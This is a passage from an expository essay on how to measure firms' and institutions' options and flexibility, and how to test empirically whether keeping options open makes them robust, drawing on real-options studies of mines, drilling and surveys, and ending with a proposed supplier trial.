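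A commitment can also be useful because it changes what other people do. Suppose next year's price in the factory example is uncertain only because the government might change a tax. As long as the government keeps that freedom, the firm waits, and half the time it never builds. If the government guarantees a price of 10, the firm builds at once. A measure that counted only the government's choices would record a loss, although the government may have gained by limiting them.

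Such a promise works only if breaking it would be impossible or would bring a loss. Shachter and Mandelbaum's definition of a decision reflects this. A person who can change their mind without losing anything hasn't yet decided, but even an informal understanding is a decision if breaking it would bring a loss.

### Surprises outside the model

If a model includes every relevant choice and uncertainty, ordinary decision analysis accounts for flexibility automatically, because a plan that allows useful reactions has a higher expected value. Shachter and Mandelbaum propose exaggerating the uncertainty already in the model to allow for any that is missing.

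They begin with the certain equivalent, the sure amount of money that a person considers as good as an uncertain sum X. For someone with constant risk aversion r, it is

CE(X|r) = −(1/r) ln E[e^(−rX)].

With r = 0.1, an even chance of 14 or 30 is worth 19.1 instead of its average of 22. Multiplying every outcome by k exaggerates the uncertainty, and

CE(kX|r) = k × CE(X|kr).

Comparing two stretched plans is therefore the same as comparing the original plans for a person who is k times as risk-averse. Shachter and Mandelbaum call plan X more flexible than plan Y if CE(X|kr) is at least as high as CE(Y|kr) for every k above some level. If this holds for every k of 1 or more, X dominates Y in flexibility.

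For outcomes that follow a bell curve, the certain equivalent is the mean minus kr/2 times the variance. Suppose one factory has an average profit of 100 with a variance of 400, and another has an average of 95 with a variance of 100. With r = 0.02, their certain equivalents are 100 − 4k and 95 − k. The first factory is better at k = 1, by 96 to 94, but the second is better once k exceeds 1.67, so the second is more flexible even though it does not dominate the first.

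The measure gives a strange result for the valley. As k grows, the certain equivalent of waiting falls towards its worst outcome, 14, while developing now remains worth 16. With r = 0.1, developing now is worth more once k exceeds about 3.4, so the irreversible choice counts as the more flexible one. This happens because the example treats the 16 as certain, leaving no uncertainty for k to increase. Shachter and Mandelbaum concede that it is hard to justify using the uncertainty in a model as a guide to what the model leaves out, and suggest that the measure may be most valuable for prompting people to think of better plans. A real developer's forecast is rarely certain, and a model that treats it as certain will make building on the valley look safer than it is.

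## Measuring options in firms, markets and institutions

The programmer of a gridworld knows every state, action and probability, and so can calculate each square's empowerment exactly. A researcher measuring a firm's options has no such list, and has to decide what counts as a state, what the firm could do, how far ahead to look and how likely each result is. The researcher also sees only the choices the firm made, not the others it could have made.

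### Building the states

In *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), van de Poll measures the options of a college that wants less teacher absence and better student results. The model divides the college's work into 36 practices with three possible states each. For example, teachers might record attendance on paper, type it into a central system, or leave it to a system that registers students automatically. This gives 3³⁶ (about 1.5 × 10¹⁷) possible profiles, which would be 57 bits if the college could choose any of them.

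It can't afford most of them. A smaller version has six practices and 729 profiles, or 9.5 bits. Every practice starts in its lowest state, and the budget is 50,000 euros. Automatic attendance alone would cost 36,500 euros. The budget covers only 389 of the profiles, or 8.6 bits. The number of real options may be lower still, because this count leaves out staff time and authority. For example, a team of teachers may decide how it enters records but not which software the whole college buys.

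Van de Poll judges a set of states by whether it keeps the differences that matter for action. If two teams have the same label but different next steps, costs or likely results, the label is too coarse. Averages can hide such differences. The college's questionnaire scored the three states 0, 5 and 10, so a team average of 5 could mean that everyone was in the middle state or that half the team was at each extreme.

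The effects of each change are even harder to find. There were only 13 teams, and the best statistical model of teacher absence explained about 1% of the variation. Van de Poll therefore had to invent the effects in the six-practice example, and acknowledges doing so.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

If a firm can order from any of three suppliers, its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If it can also choose among four delivery weeks, and the researcher records the week, there are twelve outcomes and its empowerment rises to 3.58 bits. But the firm may keep months of stock and not care which week an order arrives.

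How much detail the researcher records can reverse a comparison. A second firm has five suppliers but only one possible delivery week, so it has 2.32 bits whether or not the researcher records weeks. It has more options than the first firm if the researcher records only suppliers, but fewer if the researcher also records weeks.

If random transport delays determine the delivery week, recording that week adds two bits to the entropy of the outcome but leaves the first firm's empowerment at 1.58 bits. A researcher who used entropy to measure flexibility would therefore count unreliable deliveries as flexibility. Outcomes can also be divided too finely for the danger in question. If all three suppliers buy a part from the same factory, they amount to one option when that factory burns down.

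Shah and colleagues include a "sensor" in their formula, a matrix that explicitly selects which parts of the future state count. Bramson shows why this choice matters using Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households of two types move around a board. A researcher could record where each household lives, whether each is happy with its neighbours, or what occupies each square. The record of happiness might stay the same even if the neighbourhoods changed completely.

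Measured empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead one looks. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, compared two versions of a simulated ring in which an agent could move left or right. In one version, the effect of a move depended on when the agent made it. Median empowerment was 1.05 bits in both versions over one step, but over two steps it was 1.66 bits where timing mattered and 1.12 where it didn't. Similarly, if a firm must get a permit before it signs a lease, looking at one decision at a time would miss what the order of decisions makes possible.

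### Control that isn't there

Dividing outcomes more finely also makes estimates less reliable. Even when two variables are unrelated, a small sample will show some mutual information between them by accident. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) gives the average size of this error as roughly

(R − 1)(C − 1)/(2N) nats,

where R and C are the numbers of categories and N is the number of observations. Suppose a researcher has 200 orders from three suppliers, and the delivery date has nothing to do with the supplier. With four delivery weeks, the estimate will average about 0.02 bits. With 28 delivery days, it will average about 0.19 bits, all of it spurious. An empowerment estimate from the same records will be at least as high, because empowerment is a maximum.

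One remedy is to calculate the mutual information expected if the same suppliers and dates were paired at random, and subtract it from the estimate. Another, which *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) recommends, is to split the data into smaller sets and see whether the estimate changes. In the example, 100 orders would give about 0.39 bits, twice as much as 200 orders, which suggests that unlimited data would give about zero.

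More data won't help if the researcher has misidentified who is choosing. Tsiokos therefore uses two null controls, which are test cases where the right answer is known to be zero. In the first, the system moves but has only one available action, so its empowerment is 0 bits at every horizon. In the second, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. A correct model gives 0 bits, but a model that treats the schedule as the agent's action gives 1 bit. A researcher could easily make this mistake with a water company whose regulator sets its price at one of two levels each year. If the records list the price as the company's decision, the company would seem to have one bit of control that actually belongs to the regulator.

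Tsiokos also limits empowerment to sequences of actions that the agent can pay for out of its starting budget. If opening an account costs 2, 4 or 9 depending on the supplier, and the firm has 5, it can reach two suppliers, so its empowerment is 1 bit instead of the 1.58 bits for all three. The correction is sensible but rough. Tsiokos acknowledges that it can overstate or understate empowerment when the budget changes along the way, as a firm's does whenever a customer pays.

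### Options that nobody takes

Records of choices don't show which alternatives were available. If a firm always buys from the same supplier, it may prefer that supplier or it may have no other. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, study this problem using households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. The researchers knew every deductible on offer but not which ones each household was quoted or considered.

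The only assumption is that each household considered at least some minimum number of deductibles. If there are five deductibles and a household considers at least three, it overlooks at most two, so its choice must be among its top three. This narrows down the household's preferences without fully determining them. More than three in four households in the study must have considered less than the full list for their choices to make sense under the model. Counting the deductibles on the price list would therefore overstate most households' options.

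*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) shows that observing three or more choices from the same hidden set of options can be enough to work out how common each set is. This suits shoppers whose supermarket stocks the same brands every week. It is less promising for a firm that signs a major contract every five years, because the suppliers it can choose from will probably have changed by the third contract.

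Managers can also miss options. In van de Poll's six-practice example, a college had 389 affordable plans, but their value to it depended on how many it examined. The best plan was worth 15.9 points, where one point is a one-percentage-point improvement in an outcome or 10,000 euros. Choosing the best of the current arrangement and ten randomly picked plans gave 11.9 points on average. With fifty random plans, the average was 13.8.

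### Options on paper and in practice

A right to do something is not always a usable option. Firms that rent computing power from a cloud provider can in principle move to another, but fewer than 1% of customers switch each year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in this market was not working well. Its *Actions on cloud and business software* points to fees for moving data out and technical barriers between services.

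The fees and barriers are better evidence that customers are stuck than the 1% figure, which could also reflect satisfied customers staying. Suppose a customer would save 10,000 pounds a year by moving, but moving would cost 50,000. The move would take five years to pay for itself, so a customer with a three-year horizon would lose 20,000 pounds by moving, despite being free to leave.

The result also depends on whose options the researcher counts. Suppose two manufacturers can each buy from any of three suppliers. Each has three options, or 1.58 bits, and together they have nine possible combinations, or 3.17 bits. One manufacturer then signs exclusive contracts with two of the suppliers but remains free to buy from the third. Its rival can now buy only from the third supplier, so the rival has zero bits and the total has fallen by half. A study of the first manufacturer alone would miss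 this loss, because that manufacturer still has 1.58 bits.

Activity logs may not show whose options they record. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated a market under three sets of rules, with 16 software agents and 16 exact copies of their planning skills completing 64 route-planning tasks. Under the first set, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and kept its earnings. Under the second, the original owner licensed the copy and collected the payment, while a temporary program with no account did the work. Under the third, each copy was a successor that shared its family's duties but inherited no money.

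The tasks, routes and completion times were identical in all three runs, but the market had 40 economic participants under the first and third sets of rules and 24 under the second. A researcher with only the technical log couldn't tell who was free to spend the earnings or who had to do the next job. Gurney and Morstatter propose recording such facts separately, including who holds each position, who owes what to whom, who can make a decision binding and who can contest it. Every task in their simulation succeeded, so it doesn't show what difference the rules would make if something went wrong.

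### Proxies that become targets

Because options are hard to count, people tend to rely on proxies such as cash, spare capacity, exit rights and reversible rules. These proxies are often reasonable guides until someone has a reason to increase them for their own sake.

Cash lets a firm respond to many kinds of surprise, including ones nobody listed. But if a regulator requires a bank to hold at least 8 units of cash and it holds 10, it can use only 2 without breaking the rule. In a fable told among bank regulators, a traveller reaches a station late at night and finds one taxi, but the driver refuses to take the traveller because a local law requires one taxi to be waiting at all times. Reported cash can also overstate what a firm usually holds, because the firm can borrow money just before it reports and repay it the next day.

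Spare capacity is a poor measure of options when the resource counted is not the one in short supply. A hospital with twenty empty beds but only enough nurses to staff five of them can take five more patients. If a ministry sets a target for empty beds, the hospital can meet it by buying beds without hiring nurses, or by turning patients away.

Exit rights and reversible rules are easy to write down but hard to check, because they are promises about the future. A supplier judged on its notice period can shorten it to thirty days while raising the fee for moving data. A law that expires after two years is not fully reversible if firms build factories because of it, since the factories will remain. Legislators who want credit for caution can call a law temporary and renew it every time it is due to expire.

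A trial of an option is harder to fake than a report that the option exists. A cloud customer could move one small service to another provider and record the time and cost, and a hospital could run a drill. Such trials cost money and cover only a few options. A small service may also be much easier to move than a large one.

### Markov models of institutions

A researcher with enough observations over time can estimate the probability that an institution moves from one condition to another. Bramson's measures of robustness all start from a table of these probabilities.

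Suppose a court can be working, backlogged or collapsed. In any year, a working court has a 10% chance of becoming backlogged. A backlogged court has a 50% chance of recovering, a 40% chance of staying backlogged and a 10% chance of collapsing for good. If "working" is the condition to preserve, Bramson's measures give the following expected numbers of working years after the first year.

| Measure | Court starts | Years after a recovery count | Expected working years |
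|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Working | No | 9 |
| Reliability | Working | Yes | 59 |
| Robustness | In any of the three conditions, equally likely | Yes | 36 |

The court works well for a fairly short time before it first fails, but it usually recovers. A researcher who looked only at how often it failed would underrate it.

These figures depend heavily on rare events. If a backlogged court had a 5% chance of collapse instead of 10%, and a 45% chance of staying backlogged, reliability would rise from 59 years to 109. Twenty backlogged years without a collapse would not be enough to tell which risk is right, since the chance of such a run is 12% at the higher risk and 36% at the lower one. The table also omits any kind of disturbance that has never happened, so a high score is no evidence that the court would survive one.

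Bramson also measures how fast options disappear. The "tippiness" of a state is the share of reachable outcomes that the system can expect to lose on its next step:

1 − Σ P(next state) × (outcomes reachable from the next state)/(outcomes reachable now).

In the three-door example, thirteen rooms are reachable at the start. The Hall leaves four of them reachable, the Lottery eight and the Corridor one. If the three doors are equally likely, tippiness is 1 − (4 + 8 + 1)/(3 × 13) = 2/3. The Lottery preserves the most outcomes by this measure because the measure doesn't account for whether anyone controls which outcome occurs.

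Path dependence means that the past affects what happens next even when the present state is known. Bramson measures it by summing the squared differences between the transition probabilities with and without knowledge of the past. Suppose parliament reviews equal numbers of emergency powers introduced during a war and in peacetime, and renews 80% of the wartime powers and 20% of the peacetime ones. Overall, half are renewed and half lapse, so the path dependence on a wartime origin is (0.5 − 0.8)² + (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.18.

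If the researcher had recorded "wartime power under review" and "peacetime power under review" as different states, the score would be zero. Path dependence therefore comes partly from how the researcher defines the states. Adding history to the states removes it, but also multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer observations of each.

Bramson says that estimating the table directly from data requires observations across time, states that recur, and known or fixed intervals between observations. This usually means observing many similar systems, such as the voters of different counties, and treating them as independent even though they influence one another. Bramson notes that social data are the least likely to meet these conditions, so researchers will usually have to build a model of the institution and analyse that instead. For example, van de Poll's six practices give 729 profiles,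 so a full table would have more than half a million free probabilities to estimate from the college's 13 teams.

### A measure from interaction logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that needs far less data. Their satisfaction floor is a lower limit on goal revelation, the information that events carry about what a person was trying to do. It requires a list of N possible goals and a log divided into periods, such as visits to a help desk. From the log, a researcher calculates

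- p, the share of periods in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing
- k, the average number of listed goals attained per period, whether or not the person was pursuing them.

By chance alone, a person would attain their goal with probability q = k/N. Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose a help desk handles eight kinds of request and 75% of visitors get what they came for. If the average visit satisfies one request on the list, q is 1/8 and the floor is 1.49 bits out of a possible 3. If the average visit satisfies two requests, the floor falls to 0.79 bits, because success is weaker evidence that the desk responded to what the visitor wanted. If it satisfies six, the floor is zero, even though 75% of visitors still get what they came for.

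The floor can also be positive when people never get what they want. If visits satisfy two requests on average but never the right one, the floor is 0.42 bits, because always missing a goal also gives information about it. Anyone using the measure therefore has to check that p is higher than q.

Both statistics are averages, so ordinary sampling methods apply. With 400 independent visits, an observed success rate of 75% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Unlike the floor based on individual power, these statistics allow the goals to overlap.

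The assumptions are harder to meet. The formula requires every goal on the list to be equally common. Suppose every visitor wants a new passport and the desk gives everyone a passport and nothing else. Then p = 1 and k = 1, so the formula gives the full 3 bits, although one learns nothing from the visits because everyone wanted the same thing. The researcher must also know which goal each person had and which goals were attained, and must assume that nobody changed their mind during the visit. People's answers about their goals may be wrong, and those who gave up before reaching the desk do not appear in the log.

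Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on this floor, and their warning applies to organisations too. If help desk staff worked to raise the score, they could turn away visitors with difficult requests before logging them, which would raise p but leave people with fewer usable options.

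## Testing for cause and effect in economies and institutions

Suppose a researcher can count firms' options accurately, and finds that firms with more options are less likely to go bankrupt in a recession. The options may have saved those firms, or the firms may have started with more money, which both paid for the options and helped them survive the recession.

People make three claims about options in economies, and each needs different evidence. The first is that firms and people behave as if they value options. A researcher can test this by checking whether they wait longer, or pay more for flexibility, when the future becomes less certain. The second, stronger claim is that they want options for their own sake. Showing this requires a case in which someone gives something up for an option they know will never be useful. The third claim is that options make their owners robust. This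 claim is about results, so a researcher has to compare how similar firms fare in the same kind of shock when some have more options than others.

A firm's ordinary behaviour rarely shows why it keeps its options open. Suppose a manufacturer pays 2 a year to keep a second supplier. Its main supplier has a 5% chance of failing each year, which would cost the manufacturer 50 without a backup. The backup saves 2.5 a year on average, so a firm that cares only about profit will pay for it. So will a firm that plans for the worst case, one that dislikes depending on anybody, and one whose bank insists on a backup. If the risk of failure falls to 1%, the backup saves only 0.5 a year and the profit-seeking firm cancels it, but the other three may not. Paying for the backup suggests a preference for options themselves only if the manufacturer could never use it, for instance because it is about to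 stop making the product, and even then the reason might be habit.

### Gold mines

Mines are good for studying option-like behaviour because closing one is a large, visible decision. Suppose a mine spends $300 to produce an ounce of gold. Since closing and reopening both cost money, the owner might close the mine only if the gold price falls below $260 and reopen it only if the price rises above $360. At $310, the owner would leave the mine as it is, whether open or closed. If the price becomes more volatile, the owner has more reason to wait before paying either cost, so the closing price should fall and the reopening price should rise.

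In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) looked for this pattern in 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. They found 86 closings and 10 reopenings that happened for economic reasons rather than because of floods, strikes or exhausted ore. As the gold price fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce between 1988 and 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered for a while, but few mines reopened. The table shows the estimated chance that a mine would be open in a given year.

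| Conditions | Open the year before | Closed the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Gold price $10 higher | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| High cost per ounce | 84.1% | 8.5% |
| High fixed costs | 97.5% | 34.0% |

"High" means one standard deviation above average. Moel and Tufano use fixed costs as a rough measure of the cost of maintaining a closed mine. That maintenance cost gives the owner a reason to keep the mine open.

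The most informative result is that when volatility was one standard deviation higher, an open mine's chance of staying open rose from 91.5% to 94.0%. A manager who only recalculated the mine's expected profit each year would ignore volatility, so this is evidence that managers took the value of waiting into account. Volatility also seemed to make closed mines less likely to reopen, but with only ten reopenings, the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

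The 285 mines provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all faced the same gold price over the same ten years. When Moel and Tufano added interest rates to their analysis, the gold price no longer seemed to matter, because it had moved together with interest rates. The effect of the price returned once they adjusted for inflation. Their two proxies for the cost of closing and reopening a mine had no clear effect, although in theory this cost is what makes an owner wait. They suspect the proxies were poor. The theory is also hard to refute because, as they note, any reluctance to close a mine, such as a dislike of laying people off, can be treated as a higher closing cost.

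Moel and Tufano say they cannot distinguish the real options model from other models of forward-looking owners, because those models make nearly the same predictions. Their study therefore supports the claim that mine owners behave as if they value options, but it does not show how the owners think.

### Wells and apartment buildings

Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, used oil drilling in Texas to test both the direction and the size of companies' response to uncertainty. When expected price volatility changed, companies changed their drilling by about as much as an optimal plan would require. Companies that ignored volatility would have lost a significant amount of money. The volatility implied by the prices of options on oil futures explained drilling better than past volatility did, as one would expect if companies were looking ahead.

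Most business records leave out the projects a firm could have started but didn't. Shale gas leases are an exception. Once a firm has one producing well on a plot, it keeps the right to drill others there for as long as that well produces, often 20 to 40 years. Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2019), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied 2,853 such plots, where each new well cost about $4.7 million. They could see when firms drilled and when firms could have drilled but waited.

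Firms were between 11% and 38% more likely to drill when drilling on adjacent plots was one standard deviation higher, an effect comparable to those of gas prices and volatility. A neighbour's well reveals which depths and fracking methods work, and the response was strongest when the neighbour was experienced. But neighbours might also drill at the same time because they share good rock, so Décaire and colleagues used the fact that firms tend to drill their best plots first. If two neighbours own equally good plots, but one has nothing better and the other has nine better plots elsewhere, the first will probably drill sooner for reasons unrelated to the local rock. Drilling that followed from such differences still affected whether the firm next door drilled.

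*Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* examines the same kind of learning using 8,725 drilling options, each observed for about five years on average. A firm that delays drilling may be waiting for a neighbour to take the risk first, regardless of the gas price.

Competition can also make the value of waiting harder to observe. *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition* covers 1,214 condominium developments in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. A one-standard-deviation rise in volatility reduced the probability of building by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in prices. But when a site had many potential competitors nearby, project-specific risk did not delay building. Developers who build at once may therefore value the option to wait but expect a competitor to eliminate it.

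### When uncertainty speeds up investment

Slade (2018) found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment in copper mines and lowered the price at which many owners were willing to go ahead, so greater uncertainty does not always lead to delay.

*Waiting or Acting* reports a similar result for polluting firms in the United States. When environmental regulation became harder to predict, these firms did more research on green technology instead of holding back. To test whether the uncertainty caused this increase, the paper uses two sources of uncertainty from outside the firms: political polarisation in congressional votes on the environment, and a rule proposed in 2018.

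Option theory can explain this too, because research can give a firm an option. Suppose a research project costs 8 and gives a firm the right to build a plant later for 100. If the plant will be worth either 110 or 90, with equal probability, the firm will build only if it is worth 110, so the right is worth 5 on average and the research isn't worthwhile. If the plant will be worth either 140 or 60, again with equal probability, the right is worth 20 and the firm should start the research now.

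Real options theory can explain both delaying a project and speeding it up, so it is easy to confirm after the fact. A fair test has to specify beforehand which projects should slow down and which should speed up. *25 Years of Real Option Empirical Research in Management* concludes that management researchers have made some progress on such questions but still have much to do.

### Changing uncertainty at random

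In the studies above, uncertainty arose naturally, and whatever caused it may also have affected firms in other ways. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions*, Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2022) changed firms' uncertainty themselves. They surveyed about 4,000 firms in New Zealand and gave randomly chosen groups different information about economic growth: the average professional forecast, the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, or both. A control group received no information. Six months later, about half the firms reported what they had done.

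Such information can change both how much growth a manager expects and how sure the manager is. Kumar and colleagues could separate the effects of these two changes because their treatments produced them in different proportions. For example, suppose one message raises expected growth by 1 point, lowers uncertainty by 5 units and raises employment by 3%. Another raises expected growth by 0.2 points, lowers uncertainty by 4 units and raises employment by 2.4%. Both results fit only if employment rises by 0.6% for each unit drop in uncertainty and expected growth has no effect.

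Each extra unit of uncertainty, measured as the variance in a manager's growth forecast, reduced employment by an estimated 0.6%, the capital stock by about 0.1%, and the chance of adopting new technology or opening new facilities by 2 to 2.5 percentage points. The treatments lowered uncertainty by about 4 units on average, so the effects were considerable.

The study by Kumar and colleagues is the best evidence here that uncertainty itself changes what firms do, but it is weaker evidence that option value is the reason. Small firms cut employment more than large ones, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that small firms have more trouble borrowing. A firm that fears running out of money may stop hiring even if it sees no value in waiting for information. The results also rely on firms' reports of their own decisions, and the estimated effects were several times larger than those from an earlier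 study of large American companies.

These studies don't test whether firms want options for their own sake, because none of them offers firms an option they could never use. They also don't test whether firms with more options survive shocks better.

### Do options soften a blow?

Lucas and Boudreaux (2019), in *The Interdependence of Hierarchical Institutions*, come closer to testing robustness. They asked whether American states with more economic freedom, meaning lower taxes, less government spending and more flexible labour markets, lose fewer jobs when federal regulation increases. On average, a 1% increase in an industry's regulation was associated with 14 fewer net new jobs in a county. The reduction was about 27 jobs in the least free states and was not discernible in the freest.

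One reading is that employers in freer states had more ways to adapt. But economic freedom was not randomly assigned, so freer states may also have had something else, such as a growing population, that helped firms absorb the cost of regulation. Lucas and Boudreaux controlled for lasting differences between counties and industries and for nationwide changes, but this does not rule out that possibility. They had also expected young firms to benefit most, but found the protective effect only among older ones. A flexible labour market gives employers options partly by making workers' jobs less secure.

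### Wealth and survival

Wealth can make options look protective even when they have no effect. Suppose there are 1,000 rich firms and 1,000 poor ones. In a shock, 10% of the rich firms and 30% of the poor firms fail, whether or not they have a second supplier. If 80% of the rich firms and 20% of the poor firms have a second supplier, the failure rate is 14% among firms with one and 26% among firms without. Comparing firms of equal wealth would show that the second supplier made no difference, but researchers can make such comparisons only for characteristics that someone has measured.

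An owner's resources may affect whether a gold mine stays open. Moel and Tufano estimate that an open mine had a 65% chance of staying open if its owner had several mines, and a 37% chance if it was the owner's only one. Mines were also more likely to stay open if the owner's other mines had low costs. An owner with money from elsewhere can keep an unprofitable mine open, which preserves an option but may be a poor business decision.

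Samples that include only survivors can also mislead. Suppose 100 firms pay for spare capacity and 100 do not. The expense bankrupts 40 of the first group before any shock arrives, and 54 of the remaining 60 survive the shock. In the other group, 90 firms last until the shock and 72 of them survive it. A researcher who studies only the firms present at the time of the shock will find survival rates of 90% with spare capacity and 80% without. Among all the original firms, the rates are 54% with spare capacity and 72% without.

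Moel and Tufano guarded against this by adding mines that had closed permanently in 1997 and might have been missing from their database. They also worried that some "closed" mines were really abandoned, which would make owners seem more reluctant to reopen than they were. When they removed the 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years, the main results hardly changed.

### Rare shocks

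Even a perfect comparison needs enough shocks. Suppose 20% of ordinary firms fail when a shock hits them, and extra options reduce this to 15%. The standard formula for the number of shocked firms needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.20 and 0.15,

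n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275)/0.0025 ≈ 900.

If a shock hits 5% of firms each year, observing 900 shocked firms in each group takes 18,000 firm-years per group, or 36,000 in all. That is 3,600 firms followed for ten years. If the options reduced failures only from 20% to 18%, each group would need about 6,000 shocked firms.

A researcher with too few shocks to study may look at other outcomes, such as profits, jobs or the speed of recovery. Even if options have no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, at least one has about a 40% chance of passing the usual 5% test. The researcher could then define robustness as whichever outcome improved and claim that options make firms robust.

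### Rivals and reactions

When one firm secures more options, it can also leave other firms with fewer. Suppose 20% of firms fail in a shortage when nobody has a backup contract. If half of all firms reserve the only spare capacity in the region, their failure rate falls to 15%, but the rate among the others rises to 25%. Comparing the two groups suggests that the contracts prevent ten failures per hundred firms, although the overall rate is still 20%.

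To detect this, a researcher has to compare whole regions. This requires a larger sample because firms in the same region tend to do well or badly together. If each region has 100 shocked firms and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.05, the required number of shocked firms rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each group then needs about 5,400 shocked firms, or 54 regions.

People may also change their behaviour once a finding becomes a policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made the point about economic forecasting in 1976. Suppose firms with emergency credit survive recessions more often, so a government guarantees emergency credit to every firm. Some firms may respond by holding less cash or taking bigger risks. The policy could then fail even if the original finding was correct, because the policy changed the conditions under which the finding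 held.

### Simulated economies

In a simulation, a researcher can run the same economy twice, with the same shock, and change only the options available to its agents. This removes the problems of confounding by wealth, survivorship bias and rare events, but the result applies only to the simulated economy.

Matching the records of a real economy is not enough to validate a simulation, because different rules can produce identical records, as they did in Gurney and Morstatter's simulated market. They describe behaviour as the joint result of the rules, the agents' abilities, aims and beliefs, and chance. A researcher who is wrong about one of these may still match the data by also being wrong about another. Gurney and Morstatter say their own simulation has no bearing on incentives, efficiency or realism.

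Some researchers now use language models as the agents, so they don't have to write a decision rule for each one. But a language model's training data probably includes texts about real options. If a simulated manager delays an investment when prices become volatile, it may be repeating textbook advice that few actual managers follow. The training data may even include the study that a researcher uses to check the model.

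A stronger test is to predict the result of an experiment that is not yet public. For example, researchers could have given simulated managers the same forecasts that the New Zealand firms received, recorded the predicted changes in employment and investment, and compared these predictions with the follow-up survey. The predictions should match the results for small and large firms separately, not just the average, because the two groups responded differently. The simulation should also give similar results when researchers reword the instructions or use another model.

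In a comparable check on people, Kumar and colleagues asked managers before the trial how they would respond to a hypothetical change in uncertainty. Their answers mostly agreed in direction with what firms later did. This supports asking managers hypothetical questions, but it doesn't show that a language model would give the same answers.

Simulations are already useful for testing methods. A researcher can build one economy of firms that seek only profit and another of firms that also value keeping their options open for its own sake, then check whether a statistical test can distinguish the two. A test that fails when the right answer is known will not work on real firms.

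### Did entropic agents make money?

Claims that option-seeking software can profit in markets go back to a 2013 talk, *A new equation for intelligence*, by the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who proposed the causal entropic force with Cameron Freer. He presented Entropica, a program meant to maximise the diversity of a system's long-term futures, and said it could earn money trading stocks. His demonstration, however, used only a "simulated range traded stock". He said the program learned to buy low and sell high, and that its assets grew exponentially.

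A range-traded stock moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling. If a simulated price keeps moving between 90 and 110, a trader who buys at the bottom and sells at the top gains 22% each time, and has more than seven times the original money after ten rounds. Any program that found this pattern would therefore achieve exponential growth. Real prices can leave their range without warning, and real traders pay costs and affect prices when they trade.

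Kovach (2014), in *The Computational Theory of Intelligence*, later listed maximising profit in the stock market among Entropica's applications, without mentioning that the stock was simulated or giving any trading results. Kappen's objection also makes it unclear whether the program was maximising path entropy at all. The demonstration shows that a program found a profitable rule in an artificial market. Evidence of profit in a real market would require trading results, after costs, on prices the designers had not seen, and a comparison with simple strategies that carry the same risk.

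### A test fixed in advance

A trial with manufacturers could test whether one kind of option, a second supplier for an essential part, makes firms robust. Researchers would count a supplier only if it had delivered a trial order within 30 days, because an untested supplier may be useless in an emergency.

The shock would occur when deliveries from the main supplier stopped for more than two weeks, for a reason outside the manufacturer's control. Someone who did not know which firms had a backup would decide which interruptions qualified. A firm would count as failing if it shipped less than 80% of its usual orders over the next 90 days.

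Researchers would then randomly assign regions to three groups. Firms in the first group would get 10,000 pounds to find and test a second supplier, firms in the second would get the same amount to spend as they liked, and firms in the third would get nothing. Cash also gives firms options, so comparing the first two groups would show whether a second supplier protects firms better than cash does. Comparing each with the third group would show whether either helps. Researchers would count failures among all firms in each region, including those the programme did not pay, because backup contracts might take capacity away from other firms.

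Researchers would also have to count every firm originally offered the money, even if it declined or later closed, because otherwise the comparison would favour well-run firms that completed the programme. Counting every firm makes the effect harder to detect. If only half the firms offered money found a second supplier, and doing so cut their failure rate from 20% to 15%, the rate for the whole group would fall only to 17.5%. Each group would then need about 3,800 firms that had an interruption, instead of 900, before allowing for similarities within regions. Choosing an industry with frequent interruptions would make these firms easier to find. If 25% of firms had an interruption each year, reaching 3,800 would take 15,200 firm-years, compared with 76,000 if only 5% did.

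Firms with a second supplier might respond by keeping smaller stocks of parts, so researchers would also record stocks. The main comparison should include this reaction, because a government that paid for backup suppliers would face it too.

Before the trial, the researchers would publish these definitions, the planned analysis and the results that would count against the claim. If firms paid to find a second supplier failed as often as firms given cash, and the sample was large enough to detect a useful difference, the claim would not hold for this option and this shock. The researchers would also compare the groups after a fall in demand, when a second supplier should not help. If the firms with backup suppliers still outperformed the others by the same margin, something other than the extra supplier would probably be the cause.
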